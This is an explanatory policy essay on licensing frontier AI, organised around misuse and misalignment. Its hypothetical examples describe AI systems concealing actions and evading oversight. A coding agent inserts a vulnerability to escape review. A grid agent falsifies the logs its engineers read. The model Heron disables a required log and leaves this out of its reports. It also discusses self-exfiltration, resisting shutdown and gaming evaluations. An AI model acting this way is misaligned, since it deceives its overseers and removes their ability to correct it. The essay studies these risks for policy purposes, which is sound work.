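# Misuse and Misalignment as the Two Main Pathways to Harm from AGI, and What Licensing Would Do About Each

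## Misuse, misalignment and what a license is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Such a system could cause severe harm in two main ways. The first is misuse, in which people use the system to do harm, and the second is misalignment, in which the system itself acts against the intent of the company that built it. Since 2023, some company heads, researchers and legislators have proposed that governments guard against both by requiring a license. A developer would have to disclose its plans, test its model and obtain permission before going ahead. Others prefer published safety plans with outside audits, rules on particular uses of AI, or a halt to the most advanced work. Misuse and misalignment call for different precautions, so a single license may not be able to cover both.

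There is no agreed threshold for AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of how it means to prevent severe harm, focuses on a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The first definition requires a higher level of skill but covers a narrower range of tasks. The difference probably matters little for regulation. Shah and colleagues note that the kinds of risk they describe apply to AI in general, and most licensing proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most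 capable of their time.

### Four kinds of harm

Shah and colleagues sort the pathways to harm by "which actor, if any, has bad intent" rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks or weapons. They define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer. A developer that turned its own system on the public would fall outside this definition, though the harm would still be a concern.

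Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly. They count an output as misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the harm comes from a fact it did not have, so the joke counts as a mistake rather than misalignment.

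Misalignment covers more than AI systems that scheme. It also includes a loan-scoring system that gives applicants lower scores because they belong to a minority, and a trading system whose training rewarded undetected fraud until it came to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate.

Misalignment arises during training in one of two ways. The developer may reward the wrong thing, which is called specification gaming. Or the reward may fit several goals equally well, and the system learns an unintended one that shows only in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes software and earns a reward whenever its changes go into use after human review. It learns to get changes accepted, which is almost the same as writing good code as long as the reviewers look closely. As the developers come to trust it, they give it more permissions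 and less oversight, and it slips in a vulnerability that lets it install code with no review at all. They call this deceptive alignment, in which the system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not share and deliberately disempowers people to reach it. This risk concerns them most, but they rate the step they are least sure of, the emergence of undesirable long-term goals through misgeneralization, as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and had not observed it as of April 2025.

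Shah and colleagues name two more areas and then set them aside. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm the developer did not intend, where the system did not know that it would. Because nobody is trying to do damage, ordinary safety engineering such as testing works well, and it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They admit that this is partly because they define severe harm very strictly, as harm consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They see two exceptions where a mistake might cause severe harm: an AI that develops a dangerous technology without realizing the danger, and military uses, where competition may push armies to deploy systems despite the risk.

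Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing one person's behavior or one system's design would not have prevented them. Shah and colleagues leave these risks out because the category is large, each risk tends to need its own remedy, and the remedies are often new norms or institutions that an AI company cannot supply. Those are good reasons for a company but weaker ones for a legislature, which can create institutions, including a licensing law. Shah and colleagues also consider governance at least as important as the technical work, since a criminal turned away by a careful developer can go to a careless one.

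### One blackout, four causes

Suppose that the power grid of a large country fails and stays down for weeks.

In one version, a hacker has persuaded an AI model to find weaknesses in the grid's control software. The model did what its user asked. To keep the hacker from getting this help, the developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests, limit its strongest abilities to vetted customers, and guard the model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its protections. The grid company can also use AI to find and patch the weaknesses first.

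In a second case there is no hacker, and the grid company uses an AI agent, a system that acts over many steps with little supervision, to balance the load. In training, the agent learned to keep a reported cost figure low. It has information that the engineers would forbid what it is doing to the lines, and it alters the logs they read. Vetting customers would not help, because the customer is honest, and neither would training the model to refuse harmful requests, because nobody has made one. Better oversight during training might prevent the agent from acquiring the goal. In case that fails, it might help to have the precautions used against an untrusted insider in place, such as narrow permissions, independent logs and a monitor on everything the agent does.

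The third version resembles an example from Shah and colleagues. The agent lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, and the failure spreads. The remedies here are more routine: giving the agent the maintenance records, passing its commands through a separate system that blocks unsafe ones, and trying it on a small part of the network first.

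Harm can also occur when no AI system does anything wrong. Suppose several power companies compete on price, each using AI software that does exactly what its owners want. Each company cuts its spare capacity because the others have, and the first long heat wave causes all their systems to fail. Only a rule on spare capacity that bound every company would have prevented the blackout, because reforming any one of them would not have been enough.

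Intent matters because an adversary searches for gaps in a defense, so precautions that suffice against accidents may fail against an adversary. A malicious user is outside the system and wants access, so the defense is a barrier, but a misaligned system is already inside and has access. Monitoring is a defense against both, though it watches the user in the first case and the AI system in the second. Tests for misuse mainly measure what a model can do for a bad user, while tests for misalignment also measure what it tends to do unprompted. Shah and colleagues regard misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, which an examiner could in principle find by studying the model, whereas judging misuse requires knowing about the world around the model, including who can reach it.

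The second and third blackouts are less distinct than they seem. If the agent had the maintenance records in its data all along but had learned in training to ignore them, the mistake would count as misalignment under the broad sense of "knowingly", though it would look the same from the control room.

Shah and colleagues warn that their areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and that many real cases will mix them. In their example, a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle its own weights out of the company. The criminal is a malicious human and the system is a malicious insider, so a defense against only one of them would not stop the other. Shah and colleagues expect that applying the precautions for each area together will still make sense in such cases, but they leave open whether some combinations need precautions of their own.

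### Other ways to divide the risks

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to how most analysts then divided AI risks, into misuse and accidents, where an accident is any harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways. They argued that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes. They suggested that asking why a slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche. Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who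 was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

Dafoe later co-wrote the 2025 paper with Shah. That paper in effect keeps the structural category and splits "accident" in two, according to whether the system knew what it was doing. Shah has used blame to decide what counts as structural. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), he said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. By that test, the Uber crash doesn't fit the structural category well, because specific people turned off a brake. But they were under real pressure to do so, and a rule that removed that pressure might have done more good than better cameras.

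The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its glossary defines malicious use as using something to intentionally cause harm. This definition doesn't depend on what the developer wanted, so it includes a developer's own wrongdoing. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or a decline in people's ability to think for themselves, arise from the wide deployment of AI across society. (The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.) The report places misalignment under malfunctions, as one factor that makes people more likely to lose control of AI systems. Misalignment can be judged against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

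This arrangement avoids the question of what a machine "knows". But it puts a chatbot that invents a legal citation under the same heading as a system that resists shutdown, although better engineering may be enough to fix the first and may not be enough to fix the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts as a reliability failure the hijacking of an AI agent by instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, even though this involves malicious intent as well as a malfunction. Like Shah and colleagues, the report says that its categories overlap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts risks by impact into five areas, which include misuse and crime as well as catastrophic and existential risks. It places both loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities among the catastrophic and existential risks. The division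 by intent is the most useful of these for licensing, because it separates cases by what a regulator would have to demand.

### What a license is

A license is government permission that someone must obtain before doing something. It carries conditions, and the government can withdraw it. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), contrast licensing with penalties, which come only after someone has broken a rule. They point to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a firm typically needs permission to begin and must then report regularly to the government and follow safety rules. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, in a passage that appears in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), say licensing reverses the burden of proof, so that developing, selling or using a product is unlawful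 until the entity seeking to do so "has proven otherwise". A license can apply to a thing or activity, such as an aircraft design certified by US aviation officials, or to a company, such as a bank.

Several other regulatory instruments resemble licensing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as four separate regimes, and liability makes a fifth. A disclosure law requires a company to hand over certain facts about its model, much as publicly traded companies must file financial reports. Registration puts the company or the model on an official list and penalizes operating off the list. An audit checks the company's practices against some standard, and either an outside firm or the company's own staff can do it. Liability lets people injured by the model sue for damages. A company that meets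 its duties under any of these other regimes can go ahead without anyone's consent, whereas under licensing an official can refuse in advance.

In practice, a licensing law would include most of the other regulatory measures. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that the framework Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in the US would make a license conditional on risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and would let regulators audit applicants. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, a licensing regime also requires a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria or pre-market testing standards, all of which would take months or years to establish.

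A government can acquire the power to refuse without passing such a law. On June 2, 2026, a US executive order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which ended public access to them. On June 26, Anthropic's rival OpenAI, at the government's request, released a new model only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the outcome as licensing in all but name. That seems about half right, because official consent did come before broad release, but developers had no published criteria for earning it.

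### Training, internal use and release

A government could require a developer to get a license before training a model, before using it inside the company, or before releasing it to others.

Release is the most familiar of these, and drug approval is the usual comparison. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats two kinds of release as separate gates. The developer may offer access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can cut off an API customer who turns out to be a criminal but cannot recall published weights, so a regulator might reasonably permit API access and refuse publication of the weights.

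An agency that licenses training must decide before there is a model to test, so it can judge only the developer and its plans. Anderljung and colleagues suggest conditions such as security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* goes further and proposes that developers make a safety case for release before development begins. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Approval this early is less common in other industries, but it does exist. Experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections. Even so, Anderljung and colleagues think licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities,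 where other approaches appear inadequate.

Internal use falls between development and deployment. Anderljung and colleagues wrote of only those two stages, but they noted that developers use models themselves, and let paid testers use them, well before a wide release. Some models may never be released, because the developer prefers to sell what they produce. Internal use matters less for misuse by outsiders, who cannot easily use a model they have no access to unless they steal it. But a misaligned system can do harm even if it is never released, starting the day its developer gives it real work and access to the company's computers. A license that applied only at release would come after that day.

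## The case for licensing: one permit as a check on both dangers

The case for licensing AI took its present form in Washington between May and September 2023, in a Senate hearing, a white paper and a short framework for a law. Each included a proposal to require a permit for the most capable models, but the three proposals gave different weight to misuse and loss of control.

### From a Senate hearing to a framework

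On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the US might require licenses and tests for developing and releasing AI models above a capability threshold. His written testimony was looser. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted it as suggesting "licensing or registration requirements", along with internal and external testing before release, with the results published.

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, intentionally or unintentionally, and to say what rules they would make. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman asks for a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses, specific safety tests a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. His one example of a test was whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild" (*Some quotes from Tuesday's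 Senate hearing on AI*). That is a test for loss of control, since it concerns what a model could do on its own. He spoke of misuse mostly as something OpenAI already worked on, by training GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests and by watching for users who generate misleading election posts in bulk. He also said that he wanted a licensing scheme for the approach to AGI, and that the models of 2023 did not need one.

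Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, wanted something broader and sooner, a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any AI product about to reach a hundred million people. The developer would have to persuade qualified outside reviewers that the benefits outweighed the harms, and the agency could recall the product after release. His example was Auto-GPT, free software that let a language model act on the internet and read source code. He thought an outside agency should be satisfied about the cybersecurity risks before anyone released such software.

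*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July by Anderljung and colleagues, covers both dangers. It defines frontier models partly by the harm they could do, whether through "intentional misuse or accident". Its examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The paper gives three reasons why such models need their own rules: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers have trouble preventing misuse once a model is in use, and models spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, the weights were on several public websites within a week. The paper's proposals include assessing models for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, which means how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. Licensing is the most tentative proposal.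 The paper warns that rushed rules could be based on a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change, and that an agency without expert staff could end up serving the companies it regulates.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced their framework on September 8. Of the three, it had the most concrete legal provisions and the least about misaligned AI. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would cover "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, so it would have applied to the models Altman had wanted to exempt. It lists several kinds of misuse: sexual deepfakes of real people, child sexual abuse material and election interference. It does not mention loss of control. The closest provision is for a public database of incidents, including cases where "failures in A.I. cause harms".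 An agency could have tested for misalignment under the general requirement for testing before deployment, but the text did not require it to.

The framework was also unclear about whether companies would need permission. Its heading refers to a licensing regime, but the sentence underneath says that companies must "register". Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, a supporter's analysis, interpreted this as requiring companies to apply for and receive a license. A bill would have had to settle the matter. According to Inside Privacy (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said he had expected Congress to establish at least a "basic framework" after his testimony, and it had not.

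### The argument, step by step

Both dangers grow with the same capabilities. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to a criminal, and the same skill would help a misaligned system break out of the computers it runs on. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities. Most, such as cyberattack, persuasion and acquiring weapons, would serve either a malicious person or a misaligned system. A few matter mainly for misalignment, such as situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or used. An agency that tracks capabilities can therefore tell that both dangers are growing, but not how much each has grown, because equally capable models may differ greatly in what they tend to do.

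Next, developers know more about their models than the public does. *Certified Safe* uses a drug disaster to illustrate the problem. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common medicine for strep throat after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested it for toxicity until patients began to die. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. Buyers could not have discovered the poison themselves, and a government that only punished bad sellers would have learned of it from the deaths.

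Developers also don't have to pay for all the damage they might cause. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $100 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, five times the profit. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion, and releasing the model looks well worth it to them. Competition makes this worse, because a company that waits may lose the $100 billion to a rival and leave the public no safer.

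For ordinary products, the law narrows that gap by making companies pay for the damage they do. An October 2026 essay on the progressive news site Common Dreams argues that this approach fails for catastrophes. Liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterward. If the damage exceeds everything the company owns, or nobody is left to compensate, the threat of a lawsuit can't deter the company beforehand. The gap is arguably wider for misalignment. Arresting some malicious users can deter others, but a lawsuit can't deter a misaligned system, so prevention depends entirely on the developer's incentives.

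The conclusion is that permission should come first. The earlier steps support it, but they would equally support other measures that act before the harm, such as compulsory audits or an official power to stop a dangerous model. Licensing adds a requirement that the developer wait until the agency decides. This matters most when the evidence is poor, as it often is for misalignment. It also makes the agency's slowness or timidity more harmful, because every month of indecision holds back a model that may be safe and very useful. So the last step depends on a judgment that wrongly approving a model would do much more harm than wrongly delaying one. Advocates of licensing tend to assume this, which is easy to accept for a model that could cause a pandemic but would have been hard to accept for GPT-4.

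### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

Licensing requires a way to test models, and many later proposals resemble the one from Shevlane and colleagues. They focus on extreme risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In their scheme, capability evaluations test whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it has a propensity to do so.

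A rule of thumb connects the two kinds of test. An examiner should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". The examiner looks at the model's abilities first and assumes the worst about both its users and the model itself. If the model still could not do extreme harm, the examination can be light. If it could, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

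An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, or colludes with other AI systems against people. Shevlane and colleagues also include whether the model resists malicious users who want its dangerous abilities. But that measures a defense against misuse, and a model could refuse every criminal while pursuing a goal of its own. A licensing agency would do better to count refusals among the safeguards, so that a good score on them can't offset a bad one on shutdown.

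Shevlane and colleagues would begin the tests well before release. Developers would study smaller models for warning signs before a large training run, then test the large model at regular intervals during training. If the results are bad, the developer should delay or pause the run, and could then change the data or the training method, or build a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that a mature system of regulation could require an outside auditor or a regulator to approve a risky training run. They would also have developers test highly capable models before using them inside the company, for instance as coding assistants that might insert subtle flaws. Testing would continue after release, because users find new applications and developers give models new tools.

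By 2023, ARC Evals, a testing group, had already examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude for the ability to spread on their own before their wider release. Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest part to build. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do given a real chance to prevent it. They also warned that a developer could train a model to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen rigged cars to pass emissions tests, and that officials might trust the results too much. They considered evaluation necessary but not sufficient, which is why licensing proposals usually add other conditions.

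### What each condition does

The table sets out the usual conditions of a frontier AI license. Proposals differ in detail, and few contain all of them.

| Condition | Effect on misuse | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Measures how much help a malicious user could get, for example with a weapon | Measures whether the model could escape, deceive its overseers or sabotage software if it tried |
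| Alignment evaluation | Little direct effect | Looks for a tendency to resist shutdown, seek power or pursue unintended goals |
| Safeguard tests | Experts try to get past refusals, filters and account checks | Little effect, unless testers also treat the model as the adversary and try to defeat its monitors and permissions |
| Security of weights | Keeps thieves from copying the model and removing its protections | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself out, but does not restrain it inside the company |
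| Published risk reports | Let outsiders check the developer's reasoning, though the reports must omit details that would help attackers | Let outside researchers challenge the claim that the model is safe, usually with less need for secrecy |
| Incident reports | Reveal new ways around the safeguards | Warn other developers about training methods that produced bad behavior |
| Monitoring after release | Finds suspicious accounts and requests | Finds harmful actions by the model, if it covers internal use and the model cannot evade it |
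| Revocation | Ends access through the developer, but cannot recall published weights | Ends lawful operation, if it covers internal use and people can still shut the model down |

Nearly every condition bears on both dangers, which is the best evidence for a single permit. But an agency could apply most of them in a way that addresses only misuse. Security is the clearest example. Shevlane and colleagues ask developers to guard against outsiders, their own staff and the model itself. An inspector who checked only locks, passwords and employees' backgrounds would address the first two threats but miss the model. Similarly, a monitoring system might cover only customers' requests.

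Incident reports may be worth more for misalignment than the table suggests, because a flaw in a widely used training method could affect every model trained with it, while a trick that gets past one company's filters may fail on another's. Shevlane and colleagues imagine regulators keeping a list of high-risk or banned training approaches and adding to it when a serious report comes in. They also think companies can share alignment problems more freely than capability results, because competitors learn from capability results who is ahead and may rush in response.

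### One application

Suppose a company applies to sell access to Heron, a hypothetical model that can operate laboratory software and work on a project for days.

The examiners begin with misuse. They switch off Heron's refusals and find that it can help design vaccines and can also predict which changes would let a virus escape the immunity that vaccines produce. They then switch the refusals back on and hire biologists to try to trick Heron into making the same prediction. The biologists succeed in two of fifty attempts.

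To test for misalignment, the examiners give Heron 400 long programming tasks. In each one, it could finish sooner by turning off a log that its instructions tell it to leave running. It turns off the log in three of the tasks and does not mention this in its final reports.

The agency now has to turn these findings into a decision, and *Frontier AI Regulation* offers a four-level scale for doing so. A model with no severe risk needs no special restrictions. If the tests find no severe risk but leave notable uncertainty, the developer should limit who receives the weights and watch the model closely for perhaps a year. If the model has some severe risks and some safe uses, it needs strong guardrails. If nobody can reduce the severe risks with enough confidence, the developer should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it.

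Heron's virus predictions put it on the third level, and the remedies are fairly clear. The agency requires the company to verify the identity of customers who want the biology functions. It also bars the company from publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). The company must also repair the filter and let the biologists try again.

The missing logs are harder to classify. The guardrails Anderljung and colleagues describe for the third level are meant to prevent misuse, and checking customers' identities won't change what Heron does when it works alone. The agency could treat the three cases as uncertainty and let the company deploy Heron under close watch, or treat them as a severe risk that nobody knows how to reduce and stop deployment. It instead lets Heron answer questions and do short tasks, but Heron may not run unattended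 for customers or the company's own researchers until the company can explain the three cases and show that it has removed the cause.

The company could train Heron on similar tasks until it leaves the logs alone. That might fix the problem, or it might teach Heron to behave well only on tasks like those, so the agency keeps a second set of tasks secret. Even 400 clean runs on the secret set would show with 95 percent confidence only that Heron fails on no more than about 1 in 130 tasks, and a popular model does far more than 130 tasks a minute.

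Four months later, a customer finds a new way around the biology filter. The company reports it, and the agency suspends the biology functions but leaves the rest of the license in force. An agency can often narrow a license this way when the problem is misuse, because it can separate dangerous subjects and unvetted customers from the rest. If the company instead found Heron turning off logs during short tasks too, the agency would probably have to suspend access for every customer, because they all use the same model.

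### ControlAI's three licenses

One of the fullest designs is *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It would turn the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body set up in 2023, into an independent agency. The president would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Fees from AI companies could pay for the agency, as industry fees help pay for the FDA.

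A developer would need a training license before using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train a model. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total is a rough measure of how much computing went into a model. To apply, the developer would submit plans for reducing the risks, including a procedure for shutting down the system.

ControlAI would require a compute license for cloud providers and data centers able to perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are, so that nobody could train a large model in secret. About a hundred of the leading AI chips of 2023 would reach this limit. A facility exactly at the limit would have to run at full speed for 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the 10^25 operations that require a training license.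 Many licensed facilities could not train a frontier model alone in any reasonable time. Including them makes sense if the worry is that someone might combine several small facilities, but the rule would also cover universities and ordinary businesses.

The application license would cover anyone who builds a product on a licensed model. They would declare the product's purpose and the sector where customers would use it, and the agency would automatically approve products that closely resemble ones it had already licensed. This license addresses misuse most directly, but it also guards against someone making an approved model more capable than the version the agency examined, which is a problem for both misuse and misalignment.

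Four prohibitions accompany the licenses and apply even below the thresholds. Developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, lacks a safety case, can escape its environment, or improves or develops other AI systems. According to ControlAI, the international version, which has the same title, would also let regulators take away a violator's licenses, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally.

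The licenses thus address misuse mostly by controlling access to computing power and models, while the prohibitions address misalignment by ruling out the systems that would be hardest to control. A ban spares the agency from judging whether a superintelligent system is aligned, but it is much stricter than a license requirement. The rule against AI that develops AI would now forbid work that is well under way. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, attributed the speed of recent progress mainly to "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*.

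### Is AI enough like a drug?

Marcus and many others took their model from drug approval. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell gave four reasons why that model would fit AI badly if legislators copied it simplistically, though they did not reject approval for AI outright.

First, AI is hard to define as a product. A pill has a fixed composition and a stated use, but a developer can update a model every week, and a customer can connect it to tools that didn't exist when the examiners tested it. Second, the harms are deeply uncertain. Drug regulators usually know which injuries to look for and can estimate how often they occur, but nobody can list all the possible harms of frontier AI, let alone assign them probabilities. Third, the risks can spread. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, while a dangerous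 model can harm people who never used it, and others can copy it. Finally, the work is divided among many actors. One company trains the model, a second adapts it, and a third builds a product on it, so it may be unclear which should hold the license.

*Certified Safe*, from the same year, in effect offers an answer by using aircraft rather than drugs as its model. The Federal Aviation Administration agrees with the manufacturer early on about what the design must satisfy, rather than waiting to approve or reject a finished airplane. In the AI version, a developer planning a very large training run would first need a training authorization, which would record the developer's security measures and forecast of the model's abilities. While the model trained, the agency and the developer would write a certification basis, a list of requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an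 experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the agency would issue a deployment card stating where and how the developer could lawfully deploy it.

This deals well with two of the four objections. The deployment card defines the product by its permitted conditions of use, so the permission would not cover a large change. Because control begins before training, the agency can require security before anything has leaked. Shared responsibility is less of a problem at the frontier than elsewhere, since only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, though many businesses adapt them.

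Deep uncertainty is a harder objection to answer. *Certified Safe* reports two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. But aviation engineers know what it means for a wing to fail, and they can bend one until it breaks. For AI, *Certified Safe* concedes that writing a complete list of requirements and inventing reliable experiments for each are among the main obstacles to its plan. It puts better evaluation methods first among its urgent recommendations. Carpenter and Ezell also hoped that better tests, and experience with lighter forms of AI regulation, would make approval more workable later. Both works leave open what an agency should do if dangerous models appear before good tests exist.

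The uncertainty is also greater for misalignment than for misuse. For a biological weapon, examiners can at least describe the danger and ask experts how much the model helps. To test for misalignment, they would have to list in advance the ways a capable system might go wrong in situations no one has yet put it in. The comparison with drugs or aircraft therefore supports licensing as a check on misuse more than as a check on misalignment.

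### Who argues for licensing now

Altman, the best-known witness for licensing, changed his mind, at least for a time. In May 2025, two years after his first testimony, senators asked him how requiring the government's prior approval of models would affect America's position in a global AI race. He said such a requirement would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Blumenthal has also moved away from licensing, though less far. In a September 2026 letter to OpenAI about AI agents that had gone rogue, he called for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing and oversight" of the kind that his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require (Blumenthal, 2026).

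The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, also wants licensing, as one part of a global system. In *A Race Against Time*, Asanga Abeyagoonasekera (2025), a senior fellow of the project, warns that people could use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, and that an AGI could "evolve goals misaligned with human values" without anyone intending harm. Most of his essay is about the United Nations. He gives national licenses a single line, in a set of proposals that he credits to the project's head, Jerome Glenn. Emerj's *AGI Governance* describes the essay's proposal in more detail, saying that Congress would make transparency, safety testing and alignment with human values conditions for building or deploying AGI. The project has also asked 299 futurists to rate international arrangements. Emerj reports that an AGI agency that would certify each country's licensing procedures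 scored only 47 percent for effectiveness.

Anthropic has come close to the 2023 position. In June 2026 it called on governments to regulate models at least as seriously as cars, airplanes and drugs, according to Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*. David Sacks and other critics in Silicon Valley reply that such rules would protect Anthropic from new competitors.

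The October 2026 essay on Common Dreams went further, asking Congress to suspend share offerings by frontier developers and then make them conditional on a federal license. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and had reportedly warned investors in its draft prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own models might resist shutdown. The essay argued that no company should disclose such a danger and then sell shares before a public authority has the power to stop it. License holders would need to pass independent evaluation before deployment and carry insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm they might do. The funds would help with lesser disasters, but by the essay's reasoning they could not cover the worst.

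The timing mattered because Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. If an agency paused its training, the company would still owe more than $400 billion for machines it could not fully use. Once pension funds owned the shares, millions of households would also have a reason to oppose the pause. The essay therefore called for a power to halt training or deployment that no such contract could override.

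These advocates rely on misalignment much more than the senators did in 2023. They cite rogue agents and models that may resist shutdown, whereas the framework cited deepfakes and election interference. That makes a license seem more urgent, but it also makes the case for one depend on misalignment, which examiners find harder to test for than misuse.

Congress did not suspend the offerings. Altman had already said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of safety concerns. Anthropic went ahead with its offering in November at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a column hostile to the company.

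## The case for published safety plans, outside audits and emergency orders

Under licensing, a developer has to wait for an agency's approval. Many people who take misuse and misalignment seriously would rather let developers go ahead unless someone has a strong reason to stop them. On this view, the law should make developers publish their plans for managing severe risks, hire outside auditors to check those plans, and report serious incidents. Officials could halt a model that posed a grave danger, but developers would not need approval for each model.

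The most obvious advantage over licensing is speed. If developers released forty frontier models in a year and an agency took three months to review each, licensing would cause a combined 120 months of delay, nearly all of it for models that turned out to be safe. Emergency orders would delay only the dangerous model, provided someone identified it.

Officials would also have less discretion than under licensing. An agency that must approve every model can delay one indefinitely by asking for more tests, without ever showing that the model is dangerous. To stop a model that is already lawful, an official has to identify the danger and defend the finding.

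Finally, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous properties and which ones should worry us. They say the main task of regulation for now is arguably to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. If companies publish their plans and test results, outside researchers can compare them and find mistakes, whereas a company and a licensing agency might settle a question in private. But a licensing law could require publication too, so this is more an argument for disclosure than against licenses.

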